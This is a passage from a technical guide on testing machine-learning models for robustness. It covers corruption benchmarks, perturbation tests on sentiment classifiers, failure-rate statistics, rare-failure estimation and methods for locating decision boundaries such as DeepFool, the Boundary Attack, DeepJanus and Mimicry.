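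More severe settings were not always harder. As the glass blur increased, the Qwen models' loss fell from 7.0 points to 5.6 and then 4.1, and the InternVL models showed the same pattern. Across all models and graded perturbations, the loss fell at some step up in severity in 30.2% of cases. Saxena and colleagues regard these reversals as true model behaviour because they fixed the random seeds, but that holds only for the pictures and random draws they used. One question in 869 is worth about 0.1 points, so many small reversals might disappear with another draw. The glass-blur reversal is too large and consistent to disappear that way, but the settings may explain it. Only the width of the blur increases with severity, and a wider blur may smooth over the scrambled pixels that produce the frosted effect. A tester therefore cannot assume that a model that passes at the highest severity also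 passes at the lower ones.

Mirroring the pictures lowered the nine models' scores by 6.9 points on average, and turning them upside down lowered the scores by 10.3. But the researchers kept the original answer key, and mirroring changes the right answer to a question about which object is on the left. Some of the recorded failures may therefore be correct answers.

The team also asked the questions without the pictures. This lowered accuracy by 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a set of harder academic questions. A small loss under blur on MMMU-Pro is therefore weak evidence of robust vision, since the models were getting little from the pictures anyway. Removing the input entirely adds little work to any stage-one test.

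### The corruption benchmark of 2019 and later scores

Many of these perturbations come from ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They built it by applying 15 common types of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, which cover 1,000 classes. The corruptions fall into four groups (noise, blur, weather and digital effects), and each has five levels of severity.

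Some corruptions are much harder than others, so they divided a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that served as a yardstick. For each corruption type c,

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at severities 1 to 5) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's error rates at severities 1 to 5).

The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE, usually written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, then a standard network, scored 76.7. Its error was 57% of AlexNet's when the brightness changed, but 89% under glass blur.

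The mCE reflects both how accurate a model is on clean pictures and how much accuracy it loses on damaged ones. AlexNet's error rate on clean pictures was 43.5% and ResNet-50's was 23.9%. If a corruption raised both by 30 points, to 73.5% and 53.9%, ResNet-50 would get a corruption error of 73 despite resisting the damage no better than AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore added a relative measure, which subtracts each model's clean error before dividing. In this example, ResNet-50 would score 100, the same as AlexNet. By that measure, they found almost no progress from AlexNet to the ResNets.

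Researchers still report ImageNet-C scores. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced an image model of the same name and compared it with other large models by training a simple linear classifier on each model's features. SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on ImageNet's ordinary validation pictures, at 89.1% against 88.4%. But DINOv3 did better on ImageNet-C, where lower scores are better, with 19.6 against SigLIP 2's 30.0. PEcore scored 22.7 and DINOv2 scored 24.1. A buyer who expects damaged pictures would therefore have reason to choose DINOv3 over SigLIP 2, despite its slightly lower accuracy on clean ones.

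Comparing scores from different papers is riskier. According to *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020), researchers have prepared the ImageNet-C pictures in slightly different ways, and a score also depends on which AlexNet figures they divide by. Hendrycks and Dietterich saved even the official pictures as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a score for Gaussian noise reflects both the noise and the compression that followed it.

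### Text

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied similar tests to text with CheckList, a method and software tool. Two of CheckList's three types of test apply metamorphic relations to existing text. In an **invariance test**, the answer should stay the same after a change such as a typing error. In a **directional expectation test**, the change should move the answer in a known direction, or at least not in the opposite one. The third type, the **minimum functionality test**, uses simple new sentences whose right answers the tester knows.

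The team tried these on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative, and on two research models, BERT and RoBERTa. The perturbation tests used unlabelled tweets about airlines. The failure rates, in percent, included:

| Perturbation | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a random link or user name | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
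| Swap two neighbouring characters | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| Replace a place name | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

These figures are for systems from 2019 and 2020 and are weak evidence about current ones, but the method has lasted. The ISO draft on statistical testing uses CheckList as its example.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested paraphrase on another task, deciding whether two questions ask the same thing. They paired questions such as "Can I gain weight from not eating enough?" with versions that begin "Do you think I can". BERT failed to recognise 69.0% of these pairs as duplicates and RoBERTa missed 25.0%, although both were about 91% accurate on the usual test data. Chatbots need a more flexible oracle, because correct answers to a prompt and its paraphrase can be worded differently.

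For their invariance tests, the team recorded a failure only if the label changed and the model's probability also moved by more than 0.1. A small shift that changes the label therefore doesn't count, such as when the probability of "positive" falls from 0.52 to 0.47. This is sensible if the product displays the probability, but a user who sees only the label will still see it change. Text perturbations can also change the meaning by accident. For example, swapping two neighbouring letters turns "sacred" into "scared", and a model that then changes its answer may be right.

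CheckList also gives the tester a list of abilities to cover, including handling negation, names and the order of events. In a trial, 18 people with experience of language models each spent two hours testing BERT. Those who had the list and the tool's sentence templates found an average of 6.2 significant bugs, compared with 2.2 for those who had neither. The trial used only newly written sentences, so it is stronger evidence for systematic planning than for perturbation. The team behind Microsoft's service provided better evidence that CheckList works as a whole. They had already tested their model extensively, but found many unknown faults in a CheckList session of about five hours.

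### Tables of data

Many models take rows of a table as input, such as patient records or sensor readings. The ISO draft lists sensor degradation as a realistic perturbation and advises describing the data by its normal ranges, categories, missing values and noise. A hypothetical model that predicts whether a hospital patient will be readmitted within 30 days shows how a tester can turn this description into tests.

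To simulate measurement error, the tester bases the size of the added errors on the instrument's accuracy. If a blood-pressure monitor is accurate to within 5 units, the tester adds errors of that size to the original readings, before the software rescales them. Independent errors imitate ordinary variation, while adding 5 to every reading imitates a badly calibrated monitor. The constant error often distorts an average prediction more, because it doesn't cancel out across patients. Columns that depend on each other have to change together. If the tester changes a patient's weight but not their body-mass index, the row describes an impossible patient.

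Perturbing an input normally leaves the right answer the same, because measuring a patient differently does not change whether that patient came back. The right answer can change if the label is defined by the measured value. For example, if the model's task is to flag temperatures above 38 degrees, raising a reading from 37.9 to 38.1 should change its answer.

To test missing values, the tester deletes entries before the software fills in gaps, since the gap-filling step is part of the system under test. Deleting entries at random is a reasonable start. If the table has 20 columns and each entry has a 5% chance of deletion, about 64% of the rows will have at least one gap. But real gaps tend to have causes. A doctor may skip a kidney test because the patient looks well, and a broken laboratory machine may remove three related results at once. A test that deletes those three results from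 5% of the rows affects far fewer patients, but may cause more failures per affected patient.

### Accuracy drop and changed answers

As the earlier example of signs in fog showed, a small drop in accuracy can hide many changed answers. Saving every output lets the tester see them. Suppose a classifier gets 940 of 1,000 pictures right before the perturbation and 915 after it. The drop is 2.5 points, but the individual answers might have changed like this:

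| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 880 | 60 | 940 |
| **Wrong before** | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| **Total** | 915 | 85 | 1,000 |

The perturbation made 60 right answers wrong and 35 wrong answers right. More than 95 answers may have changed, because some of the 25 pictures that stayed wrong may have gone from one wrong label to another. The corrections do little for the people affected by the 60 new errors. They also suggest that many of the model's answers are guesses, because if a little blur can correct an answer, the right and wrong labels probably had similar scores.

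The tester also needs the table to calculate how precise the measured drop is, because the two accuracy figures alone don't show the number of breaks and repairs. With 60 breaks and 35 repairs, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 0.6 to 4.4 points. If the same drop had come from 25 breaks and no repairs, the interval would run from 1.5 to 3.5 points.

Saxena and colleagues found that at low severity on MMMU-Pro, the average perturbation broke 2.16% of answers and repaired 1.74%. Accuracy therefore fell by only about 0.4 points, although almost 4% of the answers had changed between right and wrong. For the smallest Qwen model, repairs outnumbered breaks on MMMU-Pro, so damaging the pictures appeared to improve its accuracy.

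The choice of denominator can also cause confusion. In the invented example, the 60 breaks are 6.0% of all pictures but 6.4% of those the model first got right. *VLM-RobustBench* gives two rates for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model under mild glass blur, 11.7% and 10.6%, probably for the same reason. They are roughly the rates you get by dividing the same failures by the questions first answered correctly and by all questions, respectively.

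Hendrycks and Dietterich proposed a measure that does not depend on whether the model's labels are correct. Their second benchmark, ImageNet-P, contains short sequences in which a picture changes very gradually, for instance by sliding one pixel at a time. For most perturbations, the **flip probability** is the share of steps at which the model's label differs from its label for the previous frame; for noise, the comparison is with the clean picture. It reveals erratic behaviour that accuracy misses but, like any measure of consistency, it needs to be reported alongside accuracy.

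### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the model passes every trial. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The tester looks for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a model with a higher rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 1,000 trials raises the bound to about 0.47%, and two raise it to about 0.63%.

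The same reasoning gives the pass marks for the traffic-sign specification. To keep the one-sided 95% upper bound below the 2% limit on misreadings, a model can misread at most 12 of 1,000 blurred signs. A model that misread 15 would fail, even though its measured rate would be 1.5%. For the 0.1% limit on speed signs read too high, the tester needs about 3,000 trials with no such errors.

Trials are often not independent. A tester who applies ten random noise patterns to each of 100 pictures has run the model 1,000 times, but the ten results for one picture tend to agree. If they always agreed, the test would amount to 100 trials and the bound would be about 3%. The tester learns more from 1,000 different pictures with one noise pattern each. Frames from the same video and records from the same hospital cause similar problems.

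Testing many conditions also weakens the claim. If a tester makes a separate 95% claim for each of 15 perturbation types, the chance that at least one is wrong could be more than half. To be 95% confident in all 15 together, the tester can use a stricter confidence level for each, which raises the upper bound on the failure rate after 1,000 clean trials from 0.3% to about 0.57%. A clean run on light fog also gives no bound on the failure rate in heavy fog.

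### Estimating failures too rare to count

Ordinary sampling is impractical for very rare failures. Estimating a failure probability of 1 in 100 million to within about 10% takes around 10 billion random trials. Webb and colleagues instead used **multilevel splitting**, a method from the 1950s that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones.

The method needs a number that shows how close the model is to failing. For a classifier, this can be the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the right class. The model fails when the number reaches zero. The procedure is then:

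1. Draw many perturbed inputs at random and calculate the number for each.
2. Set a level that the worst tenth of them reach, and record the proportion, 0.1.
3. Discard the other inputs, and copy the survivors at random until the collection is back to its original size.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would take it back below the level. This spreads the copies out over all the inputs that reach the level.
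5. Set a new level that the worst tenth of the new collection reach, and repeat until the level reaches zero.
6. Multiply the recorded proportions.

The invented three-pixel classifier from the opening section shows why the multiplication works. Under random noise of up to 0.15 per pixel, the dog score comes within 0.15 of the cat score, or passes it, in 1/24 of the draws. In 1/8 of those draws, the dog score is at least as high as the cat score, so the classifier outputs "dog" with probability 1/24 × 1/8 = 1/192. Eight steps with a probability of 1/10 each give 1 in 100 million, and a tester can estimate each step's probability well from a few thousand inputs.

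Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that takes six numbers describing two cars' paths and predicts whether they will collide. Earlier researchers had listed 500 properties the network should satisfy, and formal proof had shown that 172 of them could fail. Ordinary random sampling found no failures for eight of those 172, even with ten billion samples per property. Splitting found failures for all 172 and typically took 3 seconds, compared with about 3 minutes for ordinary sampling. It reported none for the other 328. The team also tested splitting on an image classifier with about two million parameters, and its estimates agreed with those from ordinary sampling in the cases ordinary sampling could handle.

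Splitting still needs many runs of the model, about 10 million per level with the team's settings of 10,000 inputs and 1,000 small changes to each. It also requires the model's scores, because a label alone does not show how close an input is to failing. The copies at each level share ancestors, so making too few random changes leaves them too similar, which can bias the estimate. Repeating the procedure with more changes helps check for this bias.

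The procedure would never finish if the true probability were zero, so Webb and colleagues stop it once the estimate falls below a chosen minimum and report zero. A reported zero is only statistical evidence, whereas a failing input proves that failure is possible. They also warn that the method may be the wrong choice against an effective adversary, who needs just one failing input, however unlikely it is to occur by chance.

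### Common errors

**Unrealistic noise.** Adding independent noise to every pixel is popular partly because it takes one line of code, but real disturbances depend on the equipment and the setting. For CT scans, Tamponi and colleagues mention the scanner model, the patient's size and the radiation dose, and noise added evenly to every picture imitates none of these well. The choice of perturbation can also change which model looks best. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) compares three models that match pictures with text, using a different set of corruptions for each of six fields. CLIP had the lowest mCE in all six, but SigLIP had a lower relative error in medical diagnosis and manufacturing. To check a synthetic perturbation, a tester can collect a few hundred inputs with real damage and see whether the model fails on them at a similar rate.

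**Training on the tested corruptions.** Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the ImageNet-C corruptions, and to say so if they did. Training on web pictures has made that rule hard to keep. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found blurred, noisy and compressed pictures in LAION, a huge web collection that many models learn from. A good ImageNet-C score may therefore mean only that the model has seen such corruptions before. *LAION-C* uses six artificial distortions designed to be unlikely to occur on the web, such as covering a picture with unrelated stickers or rebuilding it as a mosaic of other pictures.

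Li and colleagues also trained one large model on pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers and from 51.2% to 93.6% on a distortion made of vertical lines, while its accuracy on clean pictures fell from 99.8% to 99.2%. They did this to show that the distorted pictures were still recognisable, and did not recommend it as a way to make models robust.

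Training on a known disturbance can still be good engineering. If a car's camera produces motion blur, its makers should train the classifier on motion blur, and a later test on new blurred pictures fairly measures how well it handles that blur. The test does not show how the classifier will handle types of perturbation it has never seen. To get evidence of that, the team can keep one or two types out of training and use them only in the test.

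**Averaging over severities.** Suppose classifier A has error rates of 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30% at five severities of fog, and classifier B has 5, 5, 5, 5 and 80%. Both average 20%. If 99% of the foggy pictures in use are at the lowest severity and 1% are at the highest, A will be wrong on 10.2% of them and B on about 5.8%. A is the better choice where heavy fog is common, or where an error in heavy fog could kill someone. Hendrycks and Dietterich's formal definition of corruption robustness weights each corruption by how often it occurs in the real world, but their benchmark score gives all corruption types equal weight and adds up the error rates across severities without weighting them.

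Averaging over types hides even more. The largest Qwen model in *VLM-RobustBench* lost an average of about 1.7 points on MMBench across the 133 settings, but 29.4 points under the worst one. Only five settings reduced its accuracy by more than a tenth. One of those five could affect every picture the model receives if the product's software enlarges pictures first.

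## Stage two: finding and measuring the decision boundary

In stage two, the tester looks for the points where the classifier's label changes, measures how far they are from real inputs, and checks which label those points should have. The distances show how close the correctly labelled inputs came to failing, which a count of failures does not. For example, two classifiers may both label 1,000 noisy copies of a picture correctly, even though one changes its answer after a tiny, well-chosen alteration and the other only after a large one.

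### Binary search between two inputs

The simplest probe starts with two pictures that get different labels. The tester averages them pixel by pixel and runs the model on the result. If this midpoint gets the first picture's label, the label must change somewhere in the second half of the line between the two pictures. Otherwise it changes in the first half. The tester then tries the middle of that half, and so on. Each query halves the gap, so a gap of D shrinks to D/2ⁿ after n queries. Ten queries reduce a gap of 8 units to less than 0.008. The method uses only the model's labels, so it also works in black-box testing.

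The three-pixel classifier from the opening section labels (0.5, 0.6, 0.4) "cat" and (0, 0.6, 0.4) "dog". These pictures differ only in the first pixel. Darkening that pixel in the "cat" picture by 0.25 leaves the label at "cat", 0.375 gives "dog", 0.3125 gives "dog" and 0.28125 gives "cat". After these four queries, the tester knows that the label changes at a darkening between 0.281 and 0.313, and the exact value is 0.30.

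The nearest boundary point is closer, at an ℓ2 distance of 0.20, but reaching it means changing all three pixels. Binary search only tests points on one line, so it cannot find a boundary point anywhere else. A different dog picture would give a different line and usually a different distance. If the labels along the line run cat, dog, cat, dog, the search returns one of the three crossings, but not necessarily the one nearest the start. Testing about twenty evenly spaced points first, then searching between the first one labelled dog and the point before it, makes the search less likely to miss the nearest crossing.

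Searching along lines in random directions works much worse. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) note in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that it gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those ordinary attacks find. If the boundary is flat, the distance to it along any line is the shortest distance divided by the cosine of the angle between that line and the shortest route. In n dimensions, the cosine for a random direction is typically about 1/√n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 dimensions, so a random line typically reaches the boundary about 55 times as far away as the nearest point, and half of all random directions lead away from it.

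Averaging two photographs also produces a double exposure that a camera is unlikely to take. Two pieces of text have no obvious midpoint, so testers need other methods to find a language model's refusal boundary.

### Approaching the nearest boundary point

The minimum-norm problem is to find the smallest perturbation r that changes the label. The size of this r is the boundary distance described in the opening section.

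For a linear classifier with two classes, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give the exact ℓ2 solution. Let g be the current class's lead over the other class, and let w be the gradient of that lead. Then

r = −g(x) w / ‖w‖².

In the toy example, the lead is 0.6 and its gradient is (2, −1, 2), so r is about (−0.133, +0.067, −0.133). r has length 0.20 and reduces the lead to exactly zero.

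A neural network's lead is not linear, so DeepFool uses the formula as an approximation and repeats it:

1. At the current picture, compute the lead over every other class and the gradient of each lead.
2. Treat each lead as if it were linear, and estimate the distance to that class's boundary as the lead divided by the length of its gradient.
3. Step to the boundary that appears nearest.
4. If the label has not changed, repeat from the new picture.
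5. Once it has changed, multiply the total perturbation by 1.02 to make sure the picture is past the boundary.

The method can overshoot the boundary. Suppose an input is a single number x and the lead is 0.25 − x². At x = 0.25 the lead is 0.1875 and its slope is −0.5, so the first step is 0.375 long and takes the input to 0.625. The method stops there because the label has changed. But the boundary is at 0.5, which is 0.25 from the start, so the reported distance is at least 50% too large. A binary search between the original input and the result would correct this error with about ten more queries, and is worth adding after any solver.

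DeepFool can also move toward the wrong part of a curved boundary, which a binary search will not correct. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation, but it still found smaller ones than earlier methods did. On a small CIFAR-10 network, the ℓ2 norm of its perturbations averaged 3.0% of the picture's ℓ2 norm. Szegedy and colleagues' method averaged 3.9% and took more than 30 times as long. A single-gradient-step method averaged 13%, partly because Moosavi-Dezfooli's team used one step size for every picture. A tester who had only the single-step method would have judged the same network more than four times as robust.

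The **Boundary Attack** by Brendel and colleagues needs no gradients or scores. It starts from an input that already has a different label from the original picture, such as random noise, and gradually moves it closer to that picture. In each round, the attack first takes a small random step sideways, which keeps the distance to the original the same. If the label is still different, it takes a small step towards the original and checks the label again. It rejects any step that brings back the original label.

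The attack adjusts its step length as it runs. Near a flat boundary, about half of the sideways steps should keep the changed label. If far fewer do, the steps are too long for the local shape of the boundary, and the attack shortens them. It has converged when the step towards the original input shrinks to zero.

Brendel and colleagues compared the Boundary Attack with two gradient-based attacks, DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's. On a CIFAR-10 network, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was about 2% shorter than DeepFool's and 14% shorter than Carlini and Wagner's. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was about 15% longer than DeepFool's, and on handwritten digits it was 28% longer than Carlini and Wagner's. No method was best on every network, so a careful tester runs several and keeps the shortest perturbation for each picture.

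The main drawback of a label-only walk is that it can take many thousands of queries per picture. Later methods try to reduce that number. *ADBA* (2024) presents an attack that compares pairs of directions using the boundary's approximate position. The attack outperformed four leading label-only attacks on six ImageNet models while using few queries.

These methods give only an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary, as any successful attack does. The same is true of newer solvers, such as the one in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021), which adjusts the allowed size of the perturbation during the search.

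A solver may also find nothing. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026), in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, used a single-step gradient attack to find upper bounds. They observed that when training continued long past the best test result, gradients far from the boundary became so small that the computer often rounded them to zero. An attack that follows the gradient then has no direction to take. In a results file, the affected pictures can look very robust. The tester should record them as failed searches, not as large distances, and try a method such as the Boundary Attack on them.

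### From distances to a robustness curve

Once the tester has a distance for each test picture, they can draw a robustness curve without any more queries. For any budget ε, robust accuracy is the share of all test pictures that the model labels correctly and that have a boundary distance greater than ε. Suppose a model gets nine of ten pictures right, with distances of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6. Its robust accuracy is 90% when ε is 0, 60% when ε is 0.3, and 30% when ε is 0.8.

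Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, provide the data for a real example. They compared two ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, in which the training pictures include adversarial examples. The team measured distances on 100 test pictures, ten from each class, all of which both networks labelled correctly. The accuracies, in percent, were:

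| ℓ2 budget ε | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.3 | 90.8 |
| 0.1 | 51.4 | 86.3 |
| 0.25 | 1.9 | 79.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.0 | 65.4 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 0.0 | 2.7 |

Spread evenly over 3,072 values, an ℓ2 change of 0.1 shifts each value by less than half of one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, yet it changed the ordinary network's answer for almost half of the pictures. The two curves cross somewhere below 0.1, so which network is better depends on the budget. A comparison at a budget of 2 would show almost no difference between the networks.

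The figures match each network's clean accuracy multiplied by the share of the 100 pictures whose boundary was beyond the budget. For the ordinary network at 0.1, that share was 54 of 100, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The curves can therefore distinguish these two networks but would not distinguish two similar ones. They may also overstate robustness, because the distances are upper bounds and the true curve can only be on or below the measured one.

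*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) argues that this curve should be the main tool for evaluating robustness, since a result at one budget does not show how the model degrades at others. It also warns that minimum-norm attacks only estimate the curve. A fixed-budget attack, the usual method in stage three, gives only one point on the curve but can use all its computation on that point.

Distances measured on different kinds of data are not comparable. The accuracy of Paiton and colleagues' ordinary network trained on handwritten digits fell to 1.8% only at a budget of 2, eight times the budget that had the same effect on CIFAR-10. This doesn't make the digit classifier eight times as safe, because the images are different and so are the disturbances that affect them in use.

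### The shape of the boundary around a picture

A picture with a short boundary distance could be close to wrong answers in only a few directions or in many. To find out which, Paiton and colleagues searched for 50 directions leading to the boundary from each of the 100 pictures. They first looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label, then repeatedly looked for the shortest one at right angles to all the earlier ones.

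The distance to the boundary grew slowly from one direction to the next. For the ordinary network, the first direction reached the boundary within 0.25 for 98 of the 100 pictures, and the tenth did so for 89. The team then tried 100 random mixtures of the directions for each picture, using binary search to find the boundary along each one. The distance to the boundary mostly changed smoothly between the original directions. Wrong answers therefore fill large continuous regions, and a repair that blocks one known adversarial example may leave many others nearby.

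The result also helps explain why random noise can miss a boundary this close. The uniform noise in the opening section, limited to 8/255 per value, has a typical ℓ2 length of about 1.0, and 98 of these pictures have a boundary point within a quarter of that distance. But the noise is spread over all 3,072 dimensions, so its component within any given set of 50 directions has a length of only about 0.13.

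Adversarial training moved the boundary further from the pictures. Within a distance of 1, the first direction reached the boundary for 60 of the 100 pictures, and the tenth direction reached it for only 19. The training also made the boundary flatter near the pictures, which should make DeepFool's linear approximation more accurate. Replacing the ResNet-50 with a much larger network made far less difference than changing the training.

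These measurements are limited because they come from only one copy of each CIFAR-10 network and a search that was not guaranteed to find the shortest perturbations. The team also excluded the many random mixtures that reached the boundary only at impossible pixel values, such as a brightness below zero, which left as few as 40% of the mixtures for the ordinary network. The reported distances therefore describe only the directions in which a valid picture can reach the boundary.

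Burfitt and colleagues estimated how much boundary lies near the data, instead of how far away the boundary is. They found that convolutional networks, the usual design for images, were more accurate when they had less boundary near the data. The relation was less stable for fully connected networks, so this measure can't reliably replace a test set.

Some testers look for places where a network's outputs are highly sensitive to small changes in the input. Panahi, Nazerian and Pezeshki (2026) prove in *Dynamics to decision* that these places need not be on the decision boundary, and that sensitivity can even be at a local minimum on the boundary. A tester who uses sensitivity to choose where to look still has to confirm that the label changes.

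### Generating realistic boundary cases

Several tools generate boundary cases by changing the content of an input, such as the shape of a handwritten digit. Engineers may learn more from seeing a model classify a 5 with an unusual hook as a 6 than from an invisible change to 3,072 pixel values, which they may find hard to act on.

Riccio and Tonella (2020), in *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing*, built one called DeepJanus. It searches for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one that it does not. It describes each input with a few control points. For a digit, these define the curves of the pen strokes, and for a driving test they define the course of a road. Moving a control point changes the shape of the stroke or road but keeps it smooth. The search works as follows:

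1. Start with inputs that the system handles correctly. Copy each one twice and move a control point in one of the copies to form a pair.
2. Run the system on both members and give each a score that is positive for correct behaviour and negative for a failure. For digits, the score is the confidence in the right digit minus the highest confidence in any other. For a car, it is half the width of the lane minus the car's distance from the centre.
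3. Multiply the two scores. A negative product means that one member passes and the other fails, so the pair straddles the boundary.
4. Favour pairs that are close to the boundary, whose members are similar to each other, and which differ from the pairs already found. Rewarding this last property is known as **novelty search**. Without it, early versions of the tool got stuck in a small part of the boundary.
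5. Save each straddling pair in an archive if it differs enough from the nearest pair already there. If it doesn't, keep whichever of the two pairs has the more similar members.
6. Change the best pairs again, replace some of the worst with new ones from the starting inputs, and repeat.

The test produces the archive, which shows developers a range of places where the behaviour changes. The required difference in step 5 controls how many similar cases they have to look at.

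Riccio and Tonella tried DeepJanus on a digit classifier with 99.11% accuracy and on a deliberately undertrained version with 84.34%. They took 90 misclassified digits from each classifier's archive and asked people which digit they saw. For the better classifier, people recognised the original digit in 69 of the 90 pictures (77%). For the poorer one, they recognised it in 82 and were much more confident. The tool can therefore distinguish a good classifier from a bad one, but even the better classifier had many real faults near its boundary. Only one person judged each picture, so the individual verdicts are fairly weak evidence.

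The average distance of the archived digits from a standard printed digit separated the classifiers less clearly, at about 10.6 for the better one and 10.3 for the poorer one. The difference was statistically significant over ten runs, but a developer would learn more from looking at the pictures.

DeepJanus needs a way to describe inputs with control points, which nobody has for photographs of dogs or trucks. *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing* (Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) presents Mimicry, a tool that uses an image generator instead. The generator, a StyleGAN, turns a list of numbers called a latent vector into a picture. The vector's early layers mostly control shape, the middle ones texture and the last ones colour.

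Mimicry first generates a picture that the classifier labels correctly and notes the classifier's second choice. It then generates a picture of that second class and blends the two pictures' latent vectors, with a separate weight for each layer. An optimiser adjusts these weights until the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probabilities. Each boundary case has a budget of 15,000 queries. The tool needs the classifier's probabilities and a generator trained on similar data, but not gradients.

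Weißl and colleagues tested five datasets and asked about 20 people per dataset to select every class they could recognise in the generated pictures. The table gives the percentage of judgements in which people recognised at least one class and the percentage in which they still recognised the original class.

| Dataset | Any class | Original class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.5 | 46.0 |
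| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 94.4 | 41.7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 86.5 | 24.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.3 | 47.0 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) | 71.1 | 18.8 |

The figures in the first column are higher than DeepJanus's on all three datasets that both tools can handle. The second column matters more to a tester who wants pictures that people still recognise but the model gets wrong. By that measure, DeepJanus did better on handwritten digits (69.0%) and house numbers (32.8%). The study used only ten pictures per tool and dataset, so small differences mean little.

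Mimicry also uses "boundary distance" in a different sense, to mean how far the classifier's probabilities are from an even split rather than how much the picture has changed. A case with a distance of nearly zero can therefore look nothing like the picture it came from, so these distances do not belong on a robustness curve.

Unrecognisable pictures waste the time of the people who check them. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, tried to reduce their number with **truncation**, which pulls a latent vector w towards the average vector w̄:

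w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

With ψ = 1, the vector stays the same. Lower values make the pictures more typical of the training data but less varied. After truncation, the tool blends in a competing class and uses binary search to find the smallest amount of that class that changes the label. This is the same search as in the probe at the start of the section, but it follows a path of plausible pictures instead of double exposures.

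For each setting, the team generated 25 boundary pairs, and two people decided whether each relabelled picture was still a valid example of its original class. The table shows how many were valid and, in brackets, how many starting vectors the tool used. The adaptive setting lowers ψ step by step for each starting vector, and can use vectors that would otherwise fail the initial checks. The last column shows the results of a simpler search that lowers ψ until the label changes, without blending.

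| Dataset | No truncation | ψ = 0.6 | Adaptive | Truncation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 (504) | 20 (455) | 15 (161) | 19 (499) |
| FashionMNIST | 23 (431) | 24 (392) | 22 (169) | 25 (93) |
| CIFAR-10 | 13 (275) | 17 (158) | 13 (255) | 16 (266) |

On MNIST, moderate truncation raised the number of valid faults from 11 to 20, which chance would not easily explain. The rise from 13 to 17 on CIFAR-10 could be due to chance. The adaptive setting saved a lot of work on the two simpler datasets but almost none on CIFAR-10. The search without blending was by far the most efficient on FashionMNIST but not on the other datasets. A team that wants to use truncation should therefore try a few settings on its own data first.

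### Raising fog or tilt until the model fails

The tester can also look for the limits of the conditions in which a system works by increasing a physical perturbation, such as the density of fog or the tilt of a sign, until performance falls below the required level. Because the result is in physical units, engineers and customers can understand it and compare it with the intended operating limits.

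Riccio and Tonella did this with a simulated car that steers by camera. They trained one version on 30 varied roads and another on a single wavy road. DeepJanus then bent roads until each car left its lane. American highway guidelines recommend a curve radius of at least 47 feet at the test speed of 15 miles per hour, so the team counted any tighter road as outside the intended conditions. Of the better car's 142 archived failures, only one was on a road that met the guideline, and that road exceeded the minimum by less than half a foot. The other failures were on roads with an average minimum radius of about 37 feet. For the poorer car, 56 of 229 failures were on roads that met the guideline, so only that car had a serious problem on roads it was likely to drive on.

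For a classifier, the tester can raise the severity in steps and apply the pass rule at each one. The traffic-sign specification allows up to 10 degrees of rotation, and its statistical rule allows at most 12 misreadings in 1,000 signs. Suppose the classifier misreads 6 signs with no tilt, 7 at 5 degrees, 9 at 10 degrees, 21 at 15 degrees and 64 at 20 degrees. The limit is between 10 and 15 degrees. Tests at 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees give 10, 12, 15 and 18 misreadings, so the last passing angle is 12 degrees, 2 degrees beyond the specification. The tester should confirm the 12-degree result with 1,000 new signs, because choosing the last pass from several tests favours results that passed by chance.

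Testing every step up to the limit is safer than binary search, which needs fewer tests but can give the wrong answer if performance does not fall steadily. Saxena and colleagues found that a model can do better at a higher severity of glass blur than at a lower one. The tester can also record the angle at which each sign first fails. Plotting the share of signs that have not yet failed against the angle gives a version of the robustness curve in degrees.

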